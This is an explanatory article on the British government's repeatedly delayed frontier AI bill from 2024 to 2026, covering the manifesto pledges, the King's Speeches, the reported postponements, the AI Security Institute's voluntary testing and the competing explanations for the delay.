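# The United Kingdom's Deferred Frontier AI Bill, 2024 to 2026

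## What did Labour promise in 2024, and what is a frontier AI bill?

The frontier AI bill is a proposed law that the Labour Party promised in 2024 and that the government had still not published in early December 2026. It was to put legal duties on the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which policymakers call frontier models. Labour made the promise in its manifesto for the general election of 4 July 2024, which it won by a landslide. It repeated the promise in softer words thirteen days later in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for a session of Parliament. Ministers then put the bill off several times. Another Labour government, under Andy Burnham, has since replaced Keir Starmer's.

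Instead of a law, Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models with the consent of the companies that build them. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. On 18 November 2026 the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and noted that AISI is not a regulator. Twelve days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that the prospect of AI building better AI without human involvement had come a lot closer in recent months, as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His main remedy is a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he wants the G20 countries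 to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He has also acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

One government proposal does affect AI companies directly. In October 2026 ministers proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and covers the security of essential and digital services. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Smith is right, that is a large power, but it would be part of a cyber security law. As far as is publicly known, the bill Labour promised has not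 been written.

### Why frontier models get rules of their own

Most rules on AI apply to a particular use. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, for example, regulates AI in medical devices, and the Information Commissioner's Office regulates AI that processes personal data. In a March 2023 white paper (a formal statement of policy proposals), Rishi Sunak's Conservative government made this the general British approach and asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles had no statutory force, and ministers proposed no new AI regulator.

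The ministry in charge was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Burnham's government abolished in 2026. Its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, stood by use-based rules for the large majority of AI systems, because their risk depends on where and how people use them. It then explained why those rules fail for frontier AI.

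DSIT defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A developer trains such a model on a very large body of data, and the developer and many other firms then build it into products of all kinds, so any flaw in the model carries over into those products. DSIT gave the example of automated processes in healthcare and recruitment that rely on the same model, whose hidden bias leads to discrimination in both. No single regulator's remit covers the whole model, and the firms that deploy it may be badly placed to find the fault.

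DSIT illustrated the problem with a hypothetical case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company, and the tool rejects a clearly suitable applicant, who brings a discrimination claim. Investigators trace the bias to a model that a foreign company trained on skewed employment records. Under equality law, it is hard to hold anyone liable except the accountancy firm, which is the party least able to fix the model.

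DSIT was also concerned about risks more serious than bias, such as AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or design weapons and, more tentatively, autonomous systems that reduce human control. Developers do not always know what a model can do before they test it. A rule that applies only when a hospital or a bank uses the model may therefore come too late, especially if the developer has already released the model for anyone to copy. This is the main argument for placing duties on the developer at an early stage.

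A frontier AI bill is difficult partly because most of the developers are foreign. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that firms headquartered in the United States and China build the majority of the most advanced models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. DSIT had anticipated this problem, saying in 2024 that it would keep the need for extraterritorial powers under review.

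### What the Conservatives left behind

In its February 2024 response, DSIT accepted that every country would eventually want binding measures on the developers of these models, and it sketched what British ones might look like. They would apply to a small number of companies, chosen using thresholds that officials could update as the technology changed. The thresholds would use two rough indicators, the computing power used to train a model ("compute") and its scores on tests of risky capabilities. The duties might include openness about training data, risk management, corporate governance, and action against harms such as misuse or unfair bias.

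Sunak's government did not legislate. At its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 it had obtained pledges from leading developers to give the new institute priority access to their models, and Sunak had said that he would not "rush to regulate". DSIT set conditions for any future bill. Ministers would have to conclude that existing safeguards were inadequate, that they had found targeted measures that would work better, that the relevant companies might not all carry out their voluntary commitments, and that existing legal powers could not fill the gap. The bill must also not unduly dampen innovation and competition.

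DSIT had serious reasons for this caution. It thought that rules introduced too soon could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or keep useful products from the public. But the same document also gives many of the reasons not to wait. Companies compete intensely to release ever more capable models, their commercial incentives may not match the public good, and voluntary arrangements become harder to run as more firms reach the frontier. The conditions are weak because none of them has a date or a measure. Ministers judge for themselves whether the time has come to legislate, and if it has, they must also find parliamentary time for the bill.

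DSIT intended to publish an update on the proposed duties by the end of 2024, but the election came first. It had left many questions for that update, including which systems to target, how enforcement should work, and whether the state should ever be able to require a pause in a model's development.

### The manifesto and the King's Speech

Labour promised in its manifesto, *Change* (2024), to make AI models safe to develop and use by introducing "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The other half of the sentence is a pledge to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Both pledges appear in a passage on innovation, just after a plan for a Regulatory Innovation Office that would help regulators update their rules and speed up approvals.

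Labour firmly committed to making the regulation binding, whereas Sunak had relied on voluntary pledges, and to applying it only to a handful of companies. The party gave no threshold for "most powerful", named no regulator, and mentioned neither penalties nor a date. The law firm Akin, in *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024), pointed out on the day the manifesto was published that nobody had confirmed which companies would be covered.

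Labour gave more detail on its plans outside the manifesto. In opposition, Peter Kyle, its science spokesman and later technology secretary, talked of making frontier developers report their intention to train models beyond certain capabilities, test them under independent oversight and protect them with tight information security. In February 2024, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, he proposed a statutory code that would require companies to share their testing data. Another law firm's guide, Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, describes the plan as a way to put the companies' existing voluntary commitments on a statutory footing. On that account, the bill would have changed the legal force of those commitments more than their content. Because the proposal was modest, the long delay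 is harder to explain by drafting difficulties alone.

The King read out the new government's programme on 17 July 2024. According to the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on AI, with requirements for "those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". In June Labour had said it would introduce regulation, but the government now committed only to seeking legislation, of whatever kind proved appropriate. The speech also dropped the word "binding", which means little because a statute binds anyway, and "handful", which had been the only indication of how many companies the law would cover. It added no threshold, regulator, penalty or date.

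The King's Speech also contained no AI bill. In the published text, the government put the name of the relevant bill in square brackets after most of its legislative plans. The sentence on employment rights is labelled "Employment Rights Bill", but the next sentence, on AI, has no label. A few other plans also lack one, such as the tax change for private schools, so the missing label is weak evidence by itself. However, *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a think tank, counts 40 bills in the speech and its accompanying memorandum, more than in any such speech since 2005, and none of them is an AI bill. The list does include the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which ministers turned in October 2026.

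Euronews (2024) reported that many observers had predicted a law similar to the EU AI Act, the European Union's general statute on artificial intelligence. Bird & Bird found nothing about the content of the legislation in the King's Speech or its background notes, and Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* called the details "thin on the ground". Some readers nevertheless took the sentence in the speech for a bill, including Tech Monitor, which reported the same day that the government had announced one.

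### Frontier-only and combined laws

In 2024, Labour promised a frontier-only law, which would regulate the most powerful models and their severe risks and leave everything else about AI to other laws. Some writers call this approach "unbundled". A combined or "bundled" law also covers other AI matters, such as copyright, discrimination or chatbots. The best-known example is the EU AI Act, which has rules for particular uses of AI as well as for general-purpose models.

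The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works on AI and data, welcomed the plan on the day of the speech but wanted it to be a first step towards comprehensive legislation, Tech Monitor reported.

The two kinds of law overlap, because the number of companies a law covers and the number of subjects it covers are separate choices. DSIT's February 2024 outline would have applied to very few developers, yet it raised the possibility of duties on training data and unfair bias, which interest authors and job applicants at least as much as specialists in weapons or cyberattacks. A bill that covers only a handful of companies can still gain many subjects before it reaches Parliament. The choice was still open two years later, when Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which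 risks they should address.

### How a government bill becomes law

The government writes the King's Speech, and the monarch delivers it to open each session of Parliament. Sessions usually last about a year, though the one that opened in July 2024 ran into 2026. Including a bill in the speech shows that it is a priority but has no legal effect. As the Institute for Government explains, ministers may later introduce bills that the speech left out, so they could have introduced the missing AI bill at any time.

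Before drafting a bill, a department usually publishes its proposals and invites comments, which can be slow. The consultation on the 2023 white paper lasted twelve weeks, the response came out eleven months after the paper, and the process produced no bill. After a consultation, government lawyers write the text. Ministers sometimes publish a bill in draft so that MPs, peers and outsiders can examine it before it is formally introduced. They planned to do this with four of the 40 bills of 2024.

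A bill can start in either House, where its introduction, or first reading, is a formality. At second reading, members debate the bill's principle. A committee then goes through the text clause by clause, the whole House considers further amendments at report stage, and third reading completes the bill's passage through that House. The other House repeats the process, and the two must agree on a single text. The bill becomes an Act when the monarch gives Royal Assent. Even then, some duties may have no effect until ministers bring the Act's provisions into force and make secondary legislation, the detailed rules that the Act empowers them to write.

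A bill that has not passed by the end of a parliamentary session lapses unless Parliament agrees to carry it over, and a general election ends almost every bill still in progress. The 2024 election ended the Conservatives' bills on smoking and renting, and Labour had to introduce new ones. The next general election must take place by August 2029.

Ministers can legislate faster by adding clauses to a bill that Parliament is already considering, as they did in October 2026 with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. New clauses need no mention in a King's Speech and miss the second-reading debate in the House where the bill began. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee have instead asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, which would go through the full procedure, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety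 and Security Bill*. If ministers agreed, they would still have to settle the bill's scope, draft it and take it through both Houses.

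## When and how was the bill put off?

As far as is publicly known, the frontier AI bill never reached the consultation that usually comes before a government bill. Ministers put it off in stages between late 2024 and autumn 2026 but rarely announced the delays. The press reported most of them first, citing unnamed people in the government and the Labour Party. The only claim that a draft bill existed also comes from an unnamed source. On the record, ministers at first held out the prospect of legislation, then argued from early 2026 that the AI Security Institute could manage without new powers.

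### The short bill planned for 2024

Labour meant to introduce a short, narrowly drafted bill within months of taking office, according to The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (2025). The bill would have covered large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and required the companies that build them to give them to AISI for testing. It was meant to guard against models advanced enough to endanger humanity. Labour had not said in its manifesto what "binding regulation" would require, so this account, published a year after the election, is one of the fullest descriptions of the original plan.

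The trade magazine Computing described the plan similarly in *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. Neither outlet reported that AISI would gain the power to block models that did badly in its tests.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, described a slightly different duty. *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, an opinion article published by PoliticsHome in September 2025, quotes him as saying about a year earlier that only voluntary codes governed frontier AI, and that Labour would "put it on a statutory footing" and make the companies release their safety data. Companies would then report on their own tests instead of handing over their models for others to test. The remark may be older than the article implies, because Kyle's conditional "would" resembles the proposal he had made in opposition in February 2024. The article also reports that he warned that risks could come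 from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

By the end of 2024, the government had published one sentence on the subject, in the King's Speech, and Labour had published one in its manifesto. Everything else came in remarks and briefings.

### Two delays in 2025

In February 2025 Computing reported that the government had delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest. According to the magazine, ministers had already held it up repeatedly because they feared a backlash from Donald Trump's new administration. It also relayed two remarks by Labour sources to The Guardian that are hard to reconcile. A senior party source said there were still "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like", while another source suggested that a bill had been ready before Christmas and that ministers were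 reluctant to introduce it.

Both remarks could be true if officials had drafted a text that ministers had not agreed to. The two people could also disagree about what counts as a bill, since one might see a few pages of instructions to government lawyers as a finished plan and the other might not. No minister is known to have confirmed either version, and no draft has leaked. The claim that a text existed therefore comes from one anonymous person, whom another appears to contradict.

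On 7 June 2025, before the summer deadline, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the legislation by at least another year and now planned a much larger bill, which would also settle how AI companies may use copyrighted work. Kyle had told the Commons in May that a separate, "comprehensive" bill should deal with AI and copyright, but the new timetable came from unnamed sources. Several of them thought that the next King's Speech could take place in May 2026. The bill would not be ready before then, so it would have to wait for the next parliamentary session.

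A government source also told the newspaper that work on a copyright solution would "begin in earnest" once Parliament had passed the government's data bill, over which ministers were then fighting the House of Lords. In June 2025 the government intended to legislate on copyright and safety together, but while it had meetings with artists and technology companies about copyright, it had no settled policy. That Saturday Kyle made one written commitment, in a letter to MPs, to set up a cross-party working group of parliamentarians on AI and copyright. The commitment did not cover frontier safety.

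Labour had campaigned on a law covering only a handful of frontier AI companies, but Kyle was now describing a combined law. Parliament would have to settle the testing duty, which might have filled a short bill, together with one of the most bitterly contested questions in British technology policy.

### What Kendall and Narayan said

Starmer moved Kyle to the business department in September 2025, and Liz Kendall succeeded him as technology secretary. Kanishka Narayan, an MP since 2024, became AI minister at DSIT on 7 September, at the most junior ministerial rank.

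Kendall's clearest known commitment comes secondhand from Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. While questioning Narayan on 25 February 2026, Onwurah said that Kendall had promised her committee "appropriate legislation to address any gaps in AI regulation", according to the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Labour's manifesto had promised regulation outright, whereas Kendall's promise, if Onwurah reported it fairly, applied only if gaps were found.

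Onwurah therefore asked Narayan whether the government had looked for gaps in AI regulation, an analysis MPs had requested as early as 2023. Narayan answered that he had not seen "a single look" at where the gaps were across AI as a whole. He described a search by type of harm, which had found one problem, that the Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots. Ministers had asked Parliament for powers to close that gap through the Crime and Policing Bill. He said regulators also reviewed their own regimes, but he could not speak for those outside his department. On his evidence, no part of government had the job of looking for gaps across all of AI, and a commitment to fill gaps means little without that.

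Earlier in the session Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, had asked which regulators could stop the deployment of an AI system that posed serious risks, a question central to the 2024 plan. Narayan named one pre-emptive rule, the conditions on automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and said that most other regulators checked compliance after release. He argued that AISI made up for this by assessing models before release and helping developers to reduce the risks. Onwurah later asked whether the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. Narayan said that the institute's access to unreleased models was unparalleled and that he had seen no reason to change its design, though he would keep the question under review.

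A week later, in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*, Hersey (2026) reported more bluntly that the minister believed AISI needed no additional statutory powers and the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. Hersey judged that ministers now cared more about building national AI capabilities than about averting the risks.

Narayan had not announced that the bill was dead, but he had rejected the reason for its main duty. If AISI already saw every model it wanted, a law to compel access would add little. That argument depends on companies continuing to cooperate, which a statute would have required them to do. His claim that ministers could act fast has some support, since they had moved promptly on chatbots by adding powers to a bill already before Parliament. But more than a year and a half after the King's Speech of 2024, they had not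 even published a consultation paper on frontier models.

### The King's Speech of 13 May 2026

The King's Speech of May 2026, delivered while Starmer was fighting for his political survival, was supposed to open the way for Kyle's comprehensive bill but did not mention one. Joe Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the bill "conspicuously absent" and noted that Labour had repeatedly committed itself to AI legislation of some form. The 2024 speech had included a sentence on requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but the 2026 speech did not.

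The government's official list of bills did not include the frontier bill, so this delay was on the public record, whereas the delays of 2025 had come to light through unnamed sources. The omission showed that ministers had no plan for a bill in that session that they were willing to announce.

AI appeared elsewhere in the programme, according to *King's Speech 2026* (Society for Computers & Law (SCL), 2026). The government planned a Regulating for Growth Bill to create a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products in real conditions under supervision, and the government's briefing notes gave AI as one use. The NHS Modernisation Bill was partly about the promise of AI in healthcare. A National Security Bill would update the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the main law against hacking. None of these bills would have placed a duty on a company for having built a frontier model. If anything,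 a sandbox could reduce companies' obligations, since it attracts businesses by allowing some of the usual rules to be relaxed.

SCL also noted that the government had carried over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill from the previous session. The bill attracted little notice as an AI measure in May, but in October the government used it for its new clause on AI companies.

A place in the speech would not have guaranteed a frontier bill's survival. The same programme included a Digital Access to Services Bill to give digital identity a legal basis, but Burnham scrapped the digital ID scheme in his first week as prime minister.

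### The lapsed testing plan and the end of DSIT

Starmer's ministers had meanwhile worked on making pre-release testing compulsory, but the Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that this work had lapsed. The plan is known from press reporting, as the government never published a proposal. In substance it would have revived the central duty of the short bill of 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Narayan's evidence in February that AISI needed no new powers. Ministers may have changed their minds during the spring, or some may never have shared his view.

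By the time of the newspaper's report, both the government that had worked on the plan and the department in charge of AI were gone. Burnham took office in July. He abolished DSIT on his first day, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, and most of its science and technology brief went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. On 20 July, Business Matters covered the changes in Paul Jones's (2026) *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* and reported that Burnham had sacked Kyle and that Kendall had also left the government. Both had held the technology post under Starmer. Burnham kept Narayan, promoting him to minister of state and letting him attend Cabinet without the rank of a full Cabinet minister.

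The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, set out the official plan for the reorganisation. Responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates government. A new AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser, would drive overall strategy and pursue AI's opportunities for growth, prosperity and public services. Online safety moved to an enlarged culture department. Narayan's job spanned the Cabinet Office and the business department.

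The reshuffle brought AISI and the minister for AI closer to the prime minister, which could help a bill that needs agreement across Whitehall. It also split the subjects Kyle had wanted to combine. The Cabinet Office could now lead on a frontier-only bill, but a law that also dealt with chatbots or copyright would need the culture department and probably the business department.

Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, found experts divided over the abolition of DSIT. The government argued that technology underpinned every industry and public service and that a separate department risked isolating it. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, also thought DSIT had not been an unqualified success, citing low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress in important policy areas. Critics of the abolition worried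 mostly about lost time. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called it "a big mistake", and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Raconteur cited industry estimates that the upheaval could take up six months. Those estimates come from people with an interest in continuity, but even a shorter interruption would have set back a policy that had no published text for new officials to inherit.

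AI was not among Burnham's first priorities, which Ball lists as the cost of living, devolution and social care. Burnham later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give AI a Cabinet minister, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*.

### Narayan's case against a bill, autumn 2026

Pressure on the new government grew in September, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. On 16 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the previous week, but had published an article in The Times. The denial suggests that Byrne had asked about such a letter. Narayan added that ministers were keeping "the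 full range of potential interventions under consideration", which leaves room for a bill without promising one.

Narayan was less guarded at the Labour Party conference that autumn, where he said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese, he claimed that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape or surpass human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

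A shortage of power stations is not a ban, and it could end. The copyright argument is also weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating English law, because although training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, the owners generally enforce their rights by suing, and the state is unlikely to prosecute. The bigger problem is that the law Narayan relied on applies to training in Britain. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the country. Most frontier developers train their models abroad and sell access to them in Britain, so a ban on domestic training would not affect those models. Labour's promise was aimed at the companies that build the most powerful models.

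### The position in early December 2026

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British protection in its November report. One was the lack of statutory powers to access models, which Labour's short bill would have created two years earlier. Two days after the report, the government replied to the Joint Committee on Human Rights and stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators.

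On 30 November, Burnham told MPs on the Liaison Committee about his plans for an international agreement on AI safety. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that governments should settle common principles before Britain legislated further. He accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which allows ministers to add requirements, does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. He also acknowledged that the technology might force governments to start on safeguards before the G20 summit in November 2027. Business Quarter paraphrased his answer, so it is unclear how firmly he committed to the international route. It reported no timetable for a bill.

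There was no new promise in the first days of December. Business Quarter's account dates from 2 December. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, a round-up of press comment from the same week, mentions safeguards that Burnham wants before the summit but no plan to legislate at home. That week Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks.

| Date | What was expected | What happened | Who said so |
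|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | A short bill obliging developers to give AISI their models | No bill appeared | The Guardian, looking back in 2025 |
| February 2025 | Introduction after earlier delays | Ministers put the bill off to the summer at the earliest | Unnamed Labour sources, relayed by Computing |
| June 2025 | A bill that summer | Ministers put it off by at least a year and widened it to include copyright | Kyle on the record for the wider bill; unnamed sources for the timing, in The Guardian |
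| February 2026 | Legislation to fill gaps, which Kendall had promised | Narayan saw no reason to reform AISI | Narayan on the record, to the Joint Committee on Human Rights |
| 13 May 2026 | The comprehensive bill, at the earliest | The King's Speech contained no AI bill | The government's published programme, summarised by SCL |
| July 2026 | No date for a bill | Burnham abolished DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office | The Cabinet Office |
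| 18 September 2026 | Compulsory pre-release testing | The Starmer ministers' work on it had lapsed | A Guardian report |
| Autumn 2026 | A decision on whether to legislate | Narayan declined to produce a bill "for the sake of" it | Narayan on the record, reported by Breese |
| 30 November 2026 | An answer on a dedicated AI bill | Burnham put international principles first and gave no timetable | Burnham in public, paraphrased by Business Quarter |

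If ministers wait for the G20, they will have an agreement in November 2027 at the earliest, more than three years after Labour made its promise. They would then have at most 21 months to consult, draft a bill and take it through both Houses before the next general election.

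## Why did ministers keep waiting?

As far as is publicly known, no minister has fully explained why the government postponed the frontier AI bill. Journalists, campaigners and unnamed Labour sources have blamed deference to Donald Trump's administration, hopes of economic growth and a crowded agenda. Ministers have argued that existing regulators, with AISI's help, can manage without a new law. Each explanation could be true of some delays and not others. Cabinet papers or a first-hand account from a named participant would resolve much of the uncertainty, but neither has been made public, so the remaining evidence is ministers' public statements and the order of events.

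On 3 December 2024, Kyle told MPs that "the time has come to put it on a statutory footing", referring to the voluntary code for frontier developers (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). He promised not to change the code's content. He would also turn AISI into an arm's-length body so that no politician, himself included, could meddle with it. He did not think anyone could go on television and justify leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code.

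In January 2025 the government told the committee that it agreed AI-specific legislation was required and would shortly publish a consultation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). By late February the press was reporting a delay until at least the summer, and the consultation never appeared.

### Relations with the United States

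Ministers reportedly delayed the bill in February because of the Trump administration. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* described them reassessing it in light of the administration's deregulatory stance. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* went further, describing the delay as an attempt to please Trump's team. TechRepublic and Computing both drew on anonymous Labour sources who had spoken to The Guardian, and City AM cited three unnamed Labour sources, so the three articles may rely on the same few people.

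The timing partly supports them. Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. On 11 February his vice president, JD Vance, told the AI summit in Paris that governments should "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it" and criticised Europe's "excessive regulation". Reports of the delay followed within two weeks. According to TechRepublic, Chi Onwurah said on the record that her committee had asked Patrick Vallance, the science minister, whether the bill's absence was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk. Her question shows that a senior Labour MP took the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that it was right.

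The earlier dates fit this explanation less well. Kyle made his case for a statute four weeks after Trump won the presidential election, when ministers could already foresee the change in Washington. The short bill was also originally due before Christmas, but missed that date while Joe Biden was still president. Computing's account of repeated delays implies that ministers may have been hesitating in private while Kyle spoke confidently in public, but nobody has said so under their own name.

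At the Paris summit, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about 60 countries supported, including France, China and India. The government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Many people read the refusal as alignment with Washington, but Vance had a different complaint, too much regulation. If anything, Britain's stated objection was a reason to test frontier models at home.

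The Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement to cooperate on AI, nuclear power and quantum computing, came in September 2025, after both of that year's reported delays to the bill. It could have influenced those delays only through its negotiations, which Starmer and Trump had set in motion at the White House in late February. Lord Rook, a Labour peer, raised the deal with Narayan at the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, citing rumours that Britain's eagerness for it was weakening its links with other countries. Narayan called the United States "a very key ally" and said he had also been meeting other governments, including those of South Korea, India, Australia, France and Norway. Neither man mentioned the bill, so the exchange doesn't show whether the deal affected legislation.

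Narayan came closer to giving an American reason for waiting on 8 July 2026, in evidence to Liam Byrne's committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee. Byrne said the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks. The committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), records Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, saying that Britain was relying on "the good graces of the Americans". Narayan disputed Maynard's view of AISI's testing but accepted that having no frontier company of its own limited what Britain could do. He called the country's access to unreleased models "very tenuous" and said it came from "capability, not statute". He said any switch to another mechanism would have to be judged against that.

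The Labour sources said ministers feared the White House, while Narayan was concerned about keeping the cooperation of a few companies. He did not say that any of them had threatened to withhold its models if Parliament passed a law. But if ministers believed that legislation might endanger their existing access to the models, they had a reason to wait whoever was president.

If fear of offending Trump had been the main obstacle to a domestic bill, Burnham should have found one easier as prime minister, because he was willing to disagree with Trump publicly. The Financial Times had reported, as Byrne told the July hearing, that Burnham's team worried about an AI policy centred on the United States. By 30 November Burnham was warning of a tipping point and calling for international safeguards, a stance that the Associated Press contrasted with Trump's dismissal of such guardrails. But he put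 an international agreement ahead of a bill. That choice gives Washington another way to influence the timetable, because the United States belongs to the G20 and can refuse to sign.

### The growth agenda

Labour had promised growth above almost everything else and expected AI to supply a good part of it. In January 2025 the government published Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Ministers accepted all 50 of his recommendations in whole or in part, as the crossbench peer Beeban Kidron noted in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *42 Lord Clement-Jones debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. They designated data centres as critical national infrastructure and planned AI Growth Zones, where developers could build them more quickly.

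Large investment pledges gave ministers a motive to avoid anything that investors might dislike. Kyle told MPs in December 2024 that companies had committed £63 billion at the government's investment summit, of which £24.3 billion was directly related to AI. Kit Malthouse, a Conservative former minister, asked for a list of the projects because, in his experience, such announcements often came to nothing. By July 2026 Narayan was crediting the growth zones with more than £28 billion of private investment.

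Only anonymous sources connect that motive directly to the bill. The person who told The Guardian that a text had been ready before Christmas 2024 said ministers held it back because they feared making Britain a less attractive place to research and run AI. City AM reported that ministers did not want to discourage investment, particularly from American technology firms. If both accounts are right, the American and growth explanations are hard to separate, because the investors ministers hoped to attract were largely American.

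Named critics have drawn the same conclusion from the government's behaviour. In the New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?*, Marina Jirotka and Keri Grieman, who research responsible technology, wrote in 2025 that ministers' hesitancy seemed "borne out of the fear of hobbling a potential cash cow". Drawing on dozens of interviews, mostly with people who asked not to be named, Dunn (2026) described in *The silent coup* a government that believed AI could solve all its problems. He reported that an Act of Parliament already contained text from a language model. His reporting is good evidence of enthusiasm for AI inside the government, but enthusiasm does not rule out regulation, since Kyle was as enthusiastic as anyone and wanted a statute.

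None of these accounts identifies a company that warned ministers it would invest less, or cites an official estimate of what the bill would cost. Either would be stronger evidence. *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, in City AM, reports that Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has accused AI companies of lobbying governments to stall regulation. He has an obvious interest, and he was talking about governments in general.

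Investors also had little reason to fear the short bill. Kyle had promised to put into law commitments that the companies had already made, keeping regulation at the same level. The duty would have fallen on a handful of developers, while much of the expected investment was in data centres. Computing blamed Britain's high power prices, carbon taxes and other levies for making data centres more expensive there than in the United States, and a testing requirement for new models would not have changed those costs. The much larger bill that Kyle proposed in 2025, which also covered copyright, could have worried investors more, but by then ministers had already missed two dates for the small one.

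Delay also has drawbacks for business. Jirotka and Grieman argued that companies might not take a risk on a smaller market with unclear rules. In August 2026 GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* made a similar complaint about finance, where a firm whose use of AI falls into a grey area has to wait for a temporary exemption or ask a regulator for an opinion case by case. However, 62 per cent of executives in a Barclays survey thought Britain had become a more attractive base than Europe, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. The executives were not necessarily AI developers, so the survey is weak evidence of how a frontier law would affect the companies it covered.

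Ministers deny that they faced such a choice. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people too often treat innovation and safety as a trade-off, and that he was more interested in where they overlap. Growth is still a very plausible motive throughout the period, but the evidence linking it directly to the bill comes from one or two unnamed people.

### The official case for relying on existing regulators

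Ministers argue in public that AI is a general-purpose technology, so each regulator should deal with it in its own field. In December 2024 Kyle said AI would be used in every office, in hospital scanning departments and in the National Grid, and he did not want a law that "tries to name every possible use of it" and ends up over-regulating. He said he had asked every regulator to assess how AI would affect its sector, with money for those that lacked the skills.

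Kyle confined this argument to what he called non-frontier AI. He wanted a statute for frontier models, and thought this consistent with the argument because sector regulators take over only once a product is in use. His successors made the same argument without the exception for frontier models. In December 2025 DSIT responded to calls for tighter rules by saying that AI was already regulated, City AM reported. In February 2026 Narayan described the British regime as "primarily sector-led rather than sweeping across the economy horizontally". On 20 May, a week after a King's Speech with no AI bill, an MP asked him in the Commons how the government was ensuring responsible development. He named AISI, a growing industry of firms that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief.

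Critics have attacked the sector-led model. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, wrote in the New Statesman that the Conservatives had handed responsibility to about 90 regulators as "a wait-and-see stop-gap", and that nobody could say who was liable when AI failed or discriminated. Jirotka and Grieman called the result piecemeal and often siloed, with too few experts. The Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted comprehensive legislation to follow the 2024 plan.

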